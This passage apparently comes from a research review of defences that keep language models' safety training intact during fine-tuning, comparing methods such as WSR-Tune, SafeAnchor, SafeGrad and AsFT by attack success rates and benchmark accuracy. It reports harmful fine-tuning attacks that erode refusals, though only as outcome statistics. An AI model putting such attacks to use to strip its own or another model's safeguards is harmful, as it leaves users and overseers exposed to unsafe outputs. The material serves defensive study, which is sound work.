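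Coverage mattered more than the length of training. When Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe, but with more than 220 prompts the rate levelled off at 4% to 6%. Coverage also matters because, in *Safety Anchor*, harmful training succeeded consistently even when each LoRA update had rank 1 and a frozen, randomly chosen input direction.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, also used a fixed set of directions. Their method, WSR-Tune, expresses each weight matrix in terms of the input directions that are strongest on harmful prompts paired with refusals. It then freezes the 10% of the resulting coefficients that most affect refusal and trains the rest. In a Llama 2 7B model with extra safety training, attacks succeeded 53.8% of the time after unrestricted fine-tuning. Freezing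 10% of the ordinary weights reduced this to 34.0%, and WSR-Tune reduced it to 14.7%.

The advantage was smaller in the published chat model, where attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.2% after freezing important weights in the usual coordinates, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune. Accuracy on GSM8K was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the protection came from choosing which coefficients to freeze, and the change of coordinates added a little more.

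Safety is harder to preserve over successive rounds of fine-tuning. In *SafeAnchor* (2026), Kim and colleagues adapted Llama 2 7B Chat to three domains in turn. With ordinary LoRA, its safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. With SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety, the score fell to 67.4. With the paper's own method, also called SafeAnchor, it fell to 85.2. That method combines Fisher-based constraints with corrective training on safety data, so its score does not measure the effect of the constraints alone.

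Results are less consistent when defences are compared under a common protocol. Seth and colleagues found that AsFT and six other training-time defences barely improved on undefended fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues found that AsFT reduced the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B Chat to 5.3%, but GSM8K accuracy was 19.7%, less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning.

An entry that Seth and colleagues label "SafeGrad/Vaccine" did much better, with a refusal rate of 93.6% on Llama 3.1 8B trained on legal text, compared with 51.9% for undefended training. The defence even raised refusals above the original model's rate of 80.3%. Vaccine is a separate method that perturbs activations during training, so this result cannot show that removing conflicting gradients caused the improvement. Each figure also comes from a single run.

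A more direct test would record the component of the weights' movement in the sensitive directions at every step, re-estimating those directions as training proceeds. If the component starts near zero and grows as t² in ordinary training, curvature coupling is a good explanation for the damage. If it is substantial from the first step, the fine-tuning updates were not perpendicular to the sensitive directions to begin with. Repeating the measurement with a fixed projector would show whether the sensitive directions change so much during training that the projector no longer captures them.
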